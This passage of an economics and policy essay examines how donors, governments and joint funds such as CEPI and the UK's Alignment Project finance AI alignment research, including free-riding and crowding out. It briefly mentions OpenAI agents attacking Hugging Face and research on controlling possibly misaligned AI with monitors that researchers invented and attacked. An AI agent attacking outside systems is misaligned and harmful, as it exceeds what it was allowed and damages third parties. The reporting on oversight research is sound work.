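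Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts the base grant at $108 million. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the researchers need. The conditional part alone is larger than the Alignment Project, which AISI's alignment team ran and which grew to about £30 million ($40 million). The full grant is nearly twice AISI's annual budget and more than ten times CAISI's funding this year, though Resolution will probably spend it over several years.

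Resolution can also pay more than a government. Its job advertisement *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* lists salaries from $236,000 to $930,000. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000, or about $193,000. Even the lowest advertised salary is about a fifth higher than that maximum, although living in Berkeley is expensive.

So governments can lose alignment researchers to donors as well as to companies. But pay doesn't explain every departure. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he was leaving for family reasons and planned to continue as an adviser. He called AISI his favourite job to date and urged others to apply. AISI was still advertising a senior alignment post in October 2026 (*Current openings*). It now considers another programme like the Alignment Project unlikely in 2026, possibly in part because it lost some of the people who ran the first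 one.

These moves reduce how much the grant adds to existing research. When a researcher leaves AISI for Resolution, the world gains only the difference between what that person would have achieved in each place. The difference could be large if Resolution offers more computing power and closer colleagues. But a donor can displace public research by hiring the people who do it, even if the government never cuts its budget. Resolution's founders acknowledge that they may worsen a shortage of experienced researchers.

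The loss would be smaller if donors drew people from companies instead. Irving thinks alignment researchers inside companies face diminishing returns and should move to government or independent non-profits, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, a summary of the interview.

### Why donors pay when governments don't

Donors can count benefits to everyone, so they may fund research that costs more than any one country would gain from it. Moskovitz and Tuna do value benefits abroad. Coefficient Giving and the couple's foundation have said they will give $4.5 billion between 2026 and 2028 to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). At least $2 billion of this is for malaria, which kills very few Americans.

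Donors may also give more weight than governments do to people who aren't born yet. Governments can care about future generations too, but future people can't vote. In Jones's model, counting just one future generation nearly doubled the best level of spending.

Donors can also decide quickly. A typical grant from Coefficient Giving needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The organisation approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after their first conversation. Resolution waited six weeks for its $160 million.

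By comparison, AISI opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 and announced its first 60 grants almost seven months later. Part of the difference is that AISI ran an open competition, which is slower but gives a chance to researchers whom a donor has never met. Irving said he and the alignment team had reviewed more than 800 applications from 42 countries.

Alignment research also needs funders who can tolerate failure. Resolution's founders think any one of their approaches will probably fail. A donor can accept those odds if one success would be valuable enough, but an official may have to explain each failure to a legislature. Some public bodies do take such risks, as the British government does with its Safeguarded AI programme.

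### Whether donors let governments hold back

Private donations reduce how much more the United States government should spend in its own interest. In the middle case of the earlier calculation, the government spent $900 million a year less than the national optimum. If donors add between $330 million and $500 million a year, the gap shrinks to between $400 million and $570 million. If they added $900 million a year, the gap would disappear, and a government that cared only about its own citizens would have no reason to spend more. Total spending would still be far below the global optimum of $3.85 billion.

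In practice, a donor's dollar and a government's dollar often aren't interchangeable, though this reasoning assumes they are, as the neutrality result does. Irving argues that government researchers have access to national security information and to policymakers, and have more credibility with other countries. For example, a donor who funds a better test of a dangerous model can't show the tester classified intelligence.

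Most empirical work on crowding out has studied how government grants displace private gifts, rather than the reverse. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, followed more than 8,000 American charities over time. They estimated that a government grant reduced private donations by about 75% of its value, so a $10 million grant left a charity with about $2.5 million more. Almost all of the fall occurred because charities did less fundraising, rather than because donors lost interest.

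We can learn little from the 75% figure about how governments respond to donors, but something similar could happen with alignment research. A group with a large private grant may stop applying for public ones, and an agency that gets few good applications has a weak case for a bigger budget.

Any crowding out so far has probably led governments to forgo increases rather than make cuts. If $1 billion from donors had displaced public money at a rate of 75%, governments would have spent $750 million less, which is about five times the three public budgets in the table combined. This kind of crowding out is hard to detect because nobody can observe budgets that governments never adopted.

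The budgets that passed show no sign of cuts. Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled between 2024 and 2025, while CAISI's annual appropriation stayed at $10 million. Britain gave AISI £240 million in 2025, according to Mint, and promised more in 2026. But growing alarm about AI probably led both donors and governments to spend more, which could have hidden some crowding out.

The Alignment Project could be evidence that governments spend less when others are willing to pay. AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the project's funding at more than £15 million. The reviewers then found about 100 very promising applications, and Irving appealed to outside funders to cover a gap of £13 million to £17 million. By February 2026, AISI had raised the total to £27 million, with help from new partners including OpenAI, which gave $7.5 million. But ministers may simply have had no more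 to give, in which case outside money paid for projects that would otherwise have gone unfunded.

Private grants can also lead to publicly funded research. Redwood Research, which depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, pioneered work on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, and AISI later took up the subject. According to *Reflections on AISI*, no developer used such controls when the institute began, so its researchers had to invent defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed such monitoring systems. AISI might have chosen the subject anyway, but Redwood's early work gave it methods to build on.

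Government underfunding may matter less if the field is short of researchers rather than money. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own growth depends mainly on staff time. In that case, extra public money might go partly to higher salaries for the same researchers. But AISI made only 60 grants in its first round although it received about 100 very promising applications, so money was still scarce in at least one programme. Governments could also train new researchers instead of competing for the existing ones.

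### The case against depending on donors

When one organisation provides so much of the money, a few people's mistakes can affect the whole field. In the earlier example, eight independent projects had an 83% chance of at least one success. Suppose instead that a single funder chose all eight based on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, every project fails, and if it is right, each has a 40% chance of success. Each project still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 49%.

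Besides funding research, Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, and it recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its own policy work in Washington. People who rely on its grants may hesitate to criticise its priorities, even if nobody asks them to stay quiet.

Coefficient Giving doesn't have to pick every project itself. Resolution plans to give several research directors substantial freedom to choose their approaches, and the $108 million base includes a small budget for grants to other groups. Public funding wouldn't automatically bring more variety either, since AISI's alignment team also had to judge which projects looked promising. Having several funders with different views would reduce the risk more than replacing one funder with another.

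Donors may also have a stake in the companies whose systems they want to make safer. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* reported that he and his wife moved this stake into a non-profit vehicle to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, about 2% of the roughly $21 billion in Moskovitz's fortune and the couple's foundation.

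Coefficient Giving has since promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The donors won't profit personally from that equity, which weakens their conflict of interest. Some conflict remains because a fall in the value of AI companies could still reduce the money available for a cause they care about.

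The next wave of donors may have stronger conflicts of interest. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported Berger's projection that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If only 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

Resolution hopes the OpenAI Foundation and people who become rich from Anthropic's listing will add to the funding for safety research. Its founders chose to stay outside the AI companies partly so they could speak loudly if they found alignment was too hard. This might be harder if their funding came from people whose wealth depended on those companies.

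Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but neither Moskovitz and Tuna nor their foundation owned a stake in OpenAI, so it doesn't show whether Redwood would investigate a company in which its main funder had a financial interest.

Public funding brings political pressure. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. Transformer reported that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. A researcher who depends on CAISI might therefore be no freer to speak than one who depends on a donor.

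Private money can also stop suddenly. The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its charitable fund couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised, including some for AI safety. A donor may also change its priorities. A hostile Fox News report, *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups*, describes how Coefficient Giving made hundreds of grants for criminal justice reform over six years. Coefficient Giving ended these grants in 2021 and moved the work to a separate organisation.

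If AI companies' share prices fell sharply, several donors could lose money at once. A fall caused by weak demand for AI might slow the development of dangerous systems and make safety research less urgent. But a serious AI accident could also cause a crash, and donors would then have less to give just when the research was most needed.

Governments aren't always more reliable than private donors. Total foreign aid fell by more than 20% in 2025, according to a press release about health aid from Coefficient Giving (2026). A research group is safer with several funders than with a single one, whether public or private. FAR.AI already has several. Resolution has only Coefficient Giving for now, but hopes to raise money from others once it can show results.

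## CEPI, a joint fund for vaccine research

Governments and donors can also pay into a joint fund that makes research grants. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) has run such a fund for vaccines since 2017. Like alignment research, vaccines for rare epidemics can protect people in many countries but earn companies little money.

### Why Ebola vaccines stalled

The West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016 killed more than 11,000 people and cost an estimated $53 billion, according to *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases*. In 2014 about 15 Ebola vaccines were already in preclinical development, the stage before tests on people. Researchers had worked on many of them for more than a decade, but the first field trials took a year to start.

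*Establishing a Global Vaccine-Development Fund* (Plotkin, Mahmoud and Farrar, 2015) blamed the economics of the industry. A new vaccine needed an investment of $500 million to $1 billion or more, and only about 7% of preclinical projects led to a licensed product. The four large manufacturers that still focused on vaccines preferred diseases with bigger markets. A company that prepared for an epidemic could also spend years on a vaccine that nobody needed.

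The low success rate means a funder has to support many candidates. If each succeeded or failed independently, two average candidates would have about a 14% chance of producing at least one licensed vaccine, and ten would have about 52%.

Governments could have paid for this work. But the people most at risk from Ebola lived in poor countries, so a rich country had little to gain at home and could hope that another would pay. Plotkin and colleagues attribute the neglect to small markets and the low priority governments gave the work. Their explanation is consistent with free-riding, but also with a lack of interest among governments.

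They proposed an international fund of at least $2 billion, a quarter of the $8 billion that the Ebola emergency had cost by then. Governments would provide half the money, and foundations and industry the rest.

### How the fund works

CEPI began in January 2017 with $460 million, almost half of the $1 billion it wanted for its first five years. Its founders were the governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, the medical charity Wellcome and the World Economic Forum. The table shows the first funders' pledges, from CEPI's launch announcement (2017), and some recent ones. The recent British and Norwegian figures come from CEPI (2026), and the European one from WAM's *European Commission commits €74 million for international coalition to strengthen global health* (2026).

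| Contributor | Pledge | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | About $125m | First five years |
| Norway | About $120m | First five years |
| Gates Foundation | $100m | First five years |
| Wellcome | $100m | First five years |
| Germany | About $10.6m | 2017, with more planned |
| European Commission | Up to €73.7m | 2026 and 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Up to $134m | 2027 to 2031 |
| Norway | $106m | 2027 to 2031 |

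These are promises rather than payments, and some are firmer than others. Germany at first committed money for only one year, and the British and European pledges are upper limits. India helped found CEPI but was still deciding how much to give when the fund opened.

CEPI's board has 12 voting members, according to *Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI)*, a profile of the organisation. Four represent investors and eight are independent, so the investors can't outvote the independent members. Plotkin and colleagues had wanted donors to hold a majority. CEPI's arrangement gives a government less control over its money, but makes it harder for one government to steer grants towards its own companies.

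CEPI chose its target diseases before it asked researchers and companies for proposals. Its first targets were MERS, Lassa and Nipah, and it aimed to develop two promising vaccines against each. It also planned to look into vaccines for Zika, Marburg and several strains of Ebola.

CEPI attaches conditions on access to its grants. *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships* quotes the aim that vaccines should go first to the people who need them to end an outbreak, "regardless of ability to pay". CEPI pays for stockpiles of experimental vaccines that researchers can use for free in clinical studies. It also works with other health bodies to get vaccines licensed and to keep prices low enough for poor countries but high enough for manufacturers to keep making them.

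*COVID-19 and Global Distributive Justice* describes further terms. A company must share its manufacturing technology with CEPI, which can take over a promising vaccine if the company abandons it. CEPI also receives part of the financial return and reinvests it.

### Whether pooling ended free-riding

If pooling had ended free-riding, the fund would raise about as much as it could usefully spend, and countries would contribute roughly in line with what they gain. The launch pledges were far out of line with those gains. Norway produces about half a percent of the world's output but provided about 26% of the money. It gave about $23 per resident, compared with about $1 in Japan. At Norway's rate per resident, Japan alone would have given almost three times CEPI's five-year goal. Neither the United States nor China was among the first funders.

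More countries soon joined. Devex's *CEPI a year in* (2018) reported that Belgium, Australia and Canada had helped to raise the total to $625 million. But CEPI had hoped to complete its fundraising by the end of 2017, and it was still $375 million short.

The next table compares CEPI's needs with the money it had secured early in each round. The third-round figures come from Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks*, with the British and Norwegian pledges of September 2026 added.

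| Round | Stated need | Money secured | Date | Share of need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2021 | $1.0bn | $0.625bn | January 2018 | 63% |
| 2022 to 2026 | $3.5bn | About $1.5bn | March 2022 | About 44% |
| 2027 to 2031 | $3.6bn | At least $1.34bn | September 2026 | At least 37% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because each total comes from a different point in its round. The third total also includes money carried over from earlier Gates and Wellcome grants, so it overstates new pledges.

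Norway pledged one billion kroner to CEPI in 2017 and the same amount for the round that begins in 2027. Over that time the amount CEPI said it needed more than tripled, so Norway's share fell from about 12% to 3%. Ethiopia also pledged money in September 2026, but its contribution must be small, because the British and Norwegian pledges already account for the whole $240 million the three countries announced.

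A gap between needs and pledges doesn't prove free-riding. CEPI sets its own target and has an interest in setting it high, and a government may give little because voters care more about other things. But research cited by CEPI suggests that the largest countries could afford to give more. It puts average future losses from pandemics at more than $700 billion a year. If the United States bore 25.5% of that, in line with its share of world output, it would lose about $178 billion a year. CEPI's new plan costs $720 million a year, so the United States would gain by paying for all of it if the plan reduced its own losses by more than about 0.4%.

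Britain's pledges suggest that governments give more when they feel threatened themselves. Britain promised CEPI £210 million in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, but only up to £100 million for the five years from 2027. Ministers justified the latest pledge partly as a way to protect the public and reduce pressure on the health service.

CEPI therefore seems to have brought together countries that were already willing to pay, and added a few more, without changing the incentives of the rest. Each government still chooses its own contribution and benefits from the vaccines however much it gives. But pooling may have been worthwhile, because a country of Norway's size could hardly have run a programme on this scale alone.

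### What the money produced

During the pandemic, CEPI supported more than ten COVID-19 vaccine candidates. Those from Moderna, Novavax, and Oxford and AstraZeneca went into international use. Others failed. CureVac's first vaccine was only 48% effective in its main trial, and the University of Queensland dropped a candidate that caused false positive results in HIV tests.

CEPI deserves only part of the credit for the successes. It gave Moderna about $1 million to make doses for the first trial, a tiny fraction of what the American government spent on the vaccine. It gave Novavax nearly $400 million, but the American government promised the company $1.6 billion. When rich countries feared for their own citizens, their national programmes spent far more than the joint fund did.

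CEPI also helped pay for the first licensed chikungunya vaccine, Valneva's Ixchiq. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in November 2023 but suspended its licence in August 2025 after reports of serious side effects. None of CEPI's three original target diseases had a licensed vaccine by the end of 2025.

Cambridge Economic Policy Associates, a consultancy commissioned by CEPI, evaluated the fund's first five years mostly favourably. CEPI's chief executive, Hatchett (2022), summarised the findings in *CEPI Publishes Independent Outcome Evaluation of CEPI 1.0*. The evaluators found that CEPI had proved its concept and filled an essential niche, but had fallen short in raising money, in working with multinational companies and poorer countries, and in clearing the later obstacles between a vaccine and its use. Hatchett didn't agree with every point but called the assessment fair.

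The current Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is a harder test because no licensed vaccine exists for the Bundibugyo virus, which causes it. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reports more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths by 13 September 2026.

Researchers have moved faster than they did in 2014. BioWorld's *Articles Tagged with "Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations"* includes a report that the Oxford Vaccine Group began work on a Bundibugyo vaccine in mid-May and was ready for a first human trial by mid-July. CEPI is backing five candidates and credits its earlier investments for the speed of its own response. But it had named several strains of Ebola as possible targets in 2017, and more than nine years later health workers still had no licensed vaccine for Bundibugyo.

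### Unequal access to COVID-19 vaccines

CEPI co-founded COVAX, a programme to supply COVID-19 vaccines to countries at every income level. Rich countries bought most of the early doses for themselves, and India, where COVAX's main supplier made its vaccines, restricted exports in 2021. About 67 countries, mostly in Africa and the Middle East, had reported no vaccinations by mid-March of that year. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but didn't reach its first billion until January 2022.

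The O'Neill Institute, a health-law centre at Georgetown University, reviewed the access terms in CEPI's vaccine contracts. It found that CEPI kept a "nuanced, robust commitment to equitable access" (quoted in Devex, *CEPI external review recommends civil society and LMIC representatives*). But the full review (CEPI, 2022) recommended standard clauses to bind subcontractors and changes to the force majeure clauses. Force majeure clauses excuse a company when it can't deliver because of events beyond its control, which could include an export ban.

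The reviewers also suggested adding a board member from civil society or another from a poorer country. WHO's *Evaluation of the COVAX Facility, COVAX Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2026) likewise calls for involving countries earlier, speeding up delivery and making governance more transparent.

In 2019, Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that had backed CEPI's launch, objected that CEPI had replaced its original access policy with a weaker and vaguer one. CEPI needed companies to accept its grants, and strict terms could have driven them away. It also had limited bargaining power because it was often a minor funder.

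### What an alignment fund could copy

An alignment fund could start with a published list of problems, as CEPI did. The three areas that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect would be obvious candidates: model organisms of misalignment, multi-agent safety and safety by design. A list would help governments see what they were paying for and notice gaps. It could also go out of date quickly, so the fund would need to keep some money for problems nobody had listed. CEPI similarly pays for vaccine technologies that researchers can adapt to unknown viruses.

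Five-year pledges would also suit alignment research, since a group can't easily hire experienced people with only one year of funding. Governments could make their pledges conditional on one another, which might reduce free-riding more than letting each country choose its own sum, as CEPI does.

Grant conditions could require researchers to publish their methods and let any developer use them, with exceptions for dangerous details. CEPI's experience suggests that the fund should apply these terms to subcontractors and agree on them before it pays. It could also keep the right to continue a project that a company abandoned. If the fund provided only a small part of a project's budget, though, a company might refuse the terms and look for money elsewhere.

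A board like CEPI's, with a majority of independent members, would reduce the influence of any one donor or government. Coefficient Giving could contribute without deciding alone which approaches received money. Countries without leading AI companies could also have seats.

### Where the comparison fails

Vaccine researchers can usually find out whether a product works by giving it to some people but not to others, then comparing how many in each group fall ill. CureVac's disappointing trial result gave funders a clear reason to stop. Alignment researchers have no equivalent test for systems more capable than today's, so a fund could keep paying for a method that will fail on those systems.

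The difference is smaller for rare epidemics, because researchers can't run a full trial without an outbreak. Plotkin and colleagues suggested that regulators might then rely on results from animals or deliberately infected volunteers. Model organisms of misalignment have a similar role, but human biology changes much less between a trial and the next outbreak than AI systems do from one generation to the next.

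An alignment fund would have an easier task than CEPI in one respect, because nobody could buy up a published alignment method. Rich countries could buy up the supply of vaccines because each dose has to be manufactured and protects only one person. The rich countries that would have to pay for alignment research should also need less persuading, since they have more to fear from misaligned AI than they had from Ebola. They may still hesitate if the research would make a rival's AI more capable, a problem that a Lassa vaccine doesn't raise.

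Alignment research would be harder to put into use than a vaccine. Once regulators license a vaccine, health services and aid agencies can buy it and give it to patients. An AI developer, however, may gain an advantage over its competitors by leaving out a safeguard that makes its product slower or more expensive.

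## National safety institutes and joint funds for alignment research

Governments and donors already run a small joint fund for alignment research, the Alignment Project. Britain's AISI launched it in July 2025, and it pools money from three governments and several AI companies and foundations. AISI also belongs to an international network of ten safety institutes. If the fund and the network offset free-riding, total spending should be moving towards the global optimum, and countries that used to pay nothing should be starting to contribute.

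### What safety institutes do with their money

AISI spends more on testing and security than on alignment, and its grants also fund work outside alignment. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes two programmes besides the Alignment Project. The Systemic AI Safety Grants, its first scheme, support 20 projects on how AI could disrupt systems such as financial markets, hospitals and energy grids. The Challenge Fund pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on problems such as cyberattacks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Alignment Project grants can be five times as large.

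Two rough methods give similar estimates of what AISI spends on alignment. Alignment is one of its seven research areas, and an equal share of its annual budget of about £66 million would be £9.4 million. Alternatively, AISI contributed at most £21 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or at most £10.5 million a year over two years, and it also covers the pay and computing costs of its own alignment team. A tenth to a fifth of the budget is therefore a reasonable guess. The share would be higher if it included research on controlling models that may be misaligned, which AISI treats as a separate area.

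The American institute, CAISI, probably spends a smaller share. It mainly publishes assessments of particular models and guidance on measurement. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* mentions assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4 Pro from DeepSeek. Such tests can reveal that a model misbehaves, but they don't provide a better way to train it.

If CAISI spends a tenth of its money on alignment, the two institutes together spend about $15 million a year on it, out of combined budgets of a little over $100 million.

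### How the Alignment Project works

The Alignment Project began with a little over £15 million. It offered researchers grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon Web Services added up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Private investors could also put venture capital into companies that develop alignment methods.

Researchers at 466 institutions applied. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Outside experts and a moderation board then assessed the full versions. The 60 winners, about 7% of applicants, received an average of roughly £450,000.

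One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested participants to a good result. Their project will model how an AI system adapts to a user's preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates. It will also study what such a system should remember. Developers can influence an AI system's behaviour by making it forget something, which no employer can do with a human worker.

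This is exploratory research, which companies tend to neglect. The grant also brings established economists into a field short of experienced people, so it may do more than raise the salaries of existing alignment researchers.

The project's advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, whose non-profit, LawZero, won one of the grants. He may have had no say in that decision, since the reviewers and the moderation board assessed the proposals. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and a larger fund would need clear rules about them.

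In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the Alignment Project's first round of grants, along with £12 million in additional funding and six new partners. AISI had planned a second round for that summer but no longer expects to hold it.

### Who paid for it

The project's public backers include the British bodies AISI, UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Canada and Australia contribute through their own safety institutes.

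Apart from AWS's computing credits, the announcements give separate figures for only two contributors. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, said the Canadian institute would provide up to $1 million through it, presumably in Canadian dollars (a little over £500,000).

| Contributor | Amount | Share of £27m |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6m | 21% |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Up to about £0.5m | Up to 2% |
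| British public bodies, Australia, and other companies and donors | About £21m | About 77% |

At least a fifth of the money is therefore private, and the true share must be higher because other companies and foundations contributed too.

The Australian contribution isn't public, but we can work out an upper limit on foreign governments' combined share of the fund. Australia joined after the launch, so its money must be part of the £12 million that AISI added later. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of that, leaving £6.4 million. Even if Australia gave all of it, Australia and Canada together would have provided about £7 million, or 26% of the fund. The real figure is probably much lower, since Microsoft and three other new partners also contributed. If Australia and those four partners had split the £6.4 million equally, the two governments' share would be about 7%.

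Canada's money also came with a condition, as CIFAR said it was "specifically to support cutting-edge Canadian research". Canada could have funded the same research through a national grant programme, though it would have had to find its own reviewers and might have attracted fewer applicants. The research can still benefit other countries, but a fund in which every government paid only for its own researchers would do little to share costs.

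### The international network

The institutes' network shares knowledge about testing but has no comparable fund. Institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024. According to the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the members aimed to advance AI safety, help governments understand the risks and suggest solutions.

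At the launch, the US Commerce Department announced research pledges of more than $11 million from governments and private funders. The money was for research on synthetic content, such as detecting AI-generated images that people use for fraud or abuse, which addresses misuse rather than alignment.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects the group's long-term priorities. The change moved the network further from alignment research.

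The network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance for outside organisations that test AI models. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. The Singaporean institute also published an essay on testing whole AI systems rather than the models inside them. The French institute advised evaluators with little money to first identify the decision a test will inform. AISI's account of the meeting mentions no joint grants.

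Common test methods are a coordination good, the type that Wulfsohn thought countries could supply without sharing costs. Each institute gains by using the same methods as the others, so the network can establish them without solving the free-rider problem. Its work could help alignment researchers indirectly by giving them better ways to check whether an alignment technique works.

### How much the fund adds

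The Alignment Project would fill only a small part of the possible shortfall. Its £27 million, spread over two years, is about $18 million a year. In the earlier calculation based on Shulman and Thornley's AI budget, spending was $3.75 billion a year below the global optimum, so the project would fill about 0.5% of the gap. If the risk is a tenth as large, the gap is about $285 million a year and the project would fill about 6% of it.

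The Alignment Project's opening budget of about $20 million exceeded a year of alignment grants from the largest donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. This is a narrower category than the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding that year. Coefficient Giving has since made a $160 million grant to Resolution, which is larger than the Alignment Project's opening budget.

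Most of the project's money probably paid for research that would not otherwise have happened, since AISI had more promising applications than it could fund.

AISI asks applicants to its Challenge Fund for "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This condition is useful but hard to enforce, because applicants have an incentive to claim that no other funder would pay. It also can't show whether another government will cut its own budget in response to AISI's funding.

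The companies' contributions are less certain to have increased total funding for alignment research. OpenAI might otherwise have spent its £5.6 million on in-house alignment research or its own grants. Even then, the transfer may have been worthwhile, since independent researchers can test assumptions that OpenAI's staff share. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, gave a similar reason for supporting the project.

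Few governments have joined the fund. Britain and Canada backed it at the start, and Australia has since joined them. Together, the three countries produce roughly 7% of the world's output. The network's other seven members, including the United States and the European Union, do not appear among the backers. Their absence doesn't prove that they are free-riding, since some may prefer to fund research at home. But there is no sign in this project that one country's payment leads others to contribute in turn.

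American companies and foundations, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, AWS and Schmidt Sciences, have been more willing to support the project than the American government has. Their support brings in money from the country that probably benefits most from alignment research, but it may also give Congress less reason to contribute.

### What the institutes publish

Other countries benefit from an institute's research only if they can use the results. The Alignment Project's grants date from February 2026, so it is too early to judge what the researchers will publish. Academics have strong career reasons to publish, but a company that receives venture capital through the project may keep its method secret or charge for it, which would make the result a club good.

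A government can quickly cut off other countries' access to its safety institute's results. In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order. CAISI continued its tests in private. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that Cairncross had pushed for security to play a larger part in evaluating models.

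The restriction was still in place in early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Members of Congress had asked in August why the reports had stopped. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months. The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

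CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finished a voluntary AI testing framework in August but had not released it.

Some secrecy is sensible. A detailed account of how a model helped a tester make a biological weapon could also help a terrorist. The Canadian institute's essay for the network recommends that evaluators share as much as they can about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous data and details of successful attacks on safeguards. CAISI could follow that advice and still publish its main findings.

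The halt mostly affects testing, since CAISI publishes little alignment research. But alignment researchers in other countries can no longer learn from its assessments which models behave badly and under what conditions. If the government applied the same rule to new alignment methods, other countries could free-ride much less on American spending.

### Why Britain pays anyway

Britain seems to fund alignment research partly for benefits that other countries can't share. Suppose the global optimum is $3.85 billion a year, as in the earlier calculation, and the world spends $500 million. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar would be worth $7.70 to the world. Britain, with about 3% of world output, would receive 23 cents of that. A British government that cared only about its own citizens would need another 77 cents of benefit to justify spending the dollar.

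When the Alignment Project began, the UK government said that solving alignment would help maintain Britain's "competitive edge" in AI. AISI also gives the government expertise it would otherwise struggle to hire. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer.

Another benefit is influence abroad. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to act as an "honest broker" between other countries on AI. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that he argued during a visit to the United Nations in September 2026 that AISI should have a leading role in AI safety and regulation.

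AISI also gets to test powerful models before their public release. Britain has no legal right to this access, which proved fragile. That same month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that Anthropic had not given AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, although AISI had already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

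The British government announced in October that it had secured access again. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was confident that AISI could test the latest models, but said that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

Similar motives led small NATO members to spend more on defence than a simple free-rider model predicts. These motives make British spending less dependent on what other countries do, but most of them are reasons to pay for testing rather than alignment research. A skilled testing team gives Britain access and influence, whereas anyone can read a published paper on alignment. National interest may therefore keep safety institutes open without adding much to their alignment budgets. In October the government promised AISI more money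 but didn't mention alignment, which is consistent with this.

### Matching and assurance contracts

A joint fund can give governments a better reason to pay by making each contribution depend on others. Suppose each extra dollar of alignment research is worth 40 cents to a country, so it won't pay for the research on its own. If other funders add $1 for every dollar it pays, its dollar buys $2 of research, worth 80 cents to it, which is still too little. If they add $2, its dollar buys $3 of research, worth $1.20 to it, so it gains by paying.

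Small countries need much larger matches. In the earlier example, the United States stops paying when another dollar would be worth $3.85 to the world. That dollar would be worth only about 12 cents to a country that receives 3% of the benefit. For that country to break even, other funders would have to add nearly $8 for each dollar it contributed.

The donor's money also has to depend on the government's contribution. If a donor offers to add $2 to a government's $1 but would spend the $2 on alignment research anyway, the government's decision changes total spending by only $1. A government that knew this would ignore the offer. Donors would have to show that they would spend the money on something else, such as malaria, if the government refused.

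In an assurance contract, each country promises to pay only if enough others make the same promise. Suppose a research programme costs $100 million and is worth $40 million to each of five countries. Any country that paid for it alone would lose $60 million. The next table shows what happens if the countries that sign split the cost equally.

| Condition in the contract | Each country's net gain if all five sign | Net gain to a country that alone refuses |
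|---|---|---|
| All five must sign | $20m | $0 |
| At least four must sign | $20m | $40m |

If all five must sign, a country that refuses loses the programme, so each has a reason to sign. If four are enough, each country would prefer to be the one left out. The other four would each pay $25 million and still gain $15 million.

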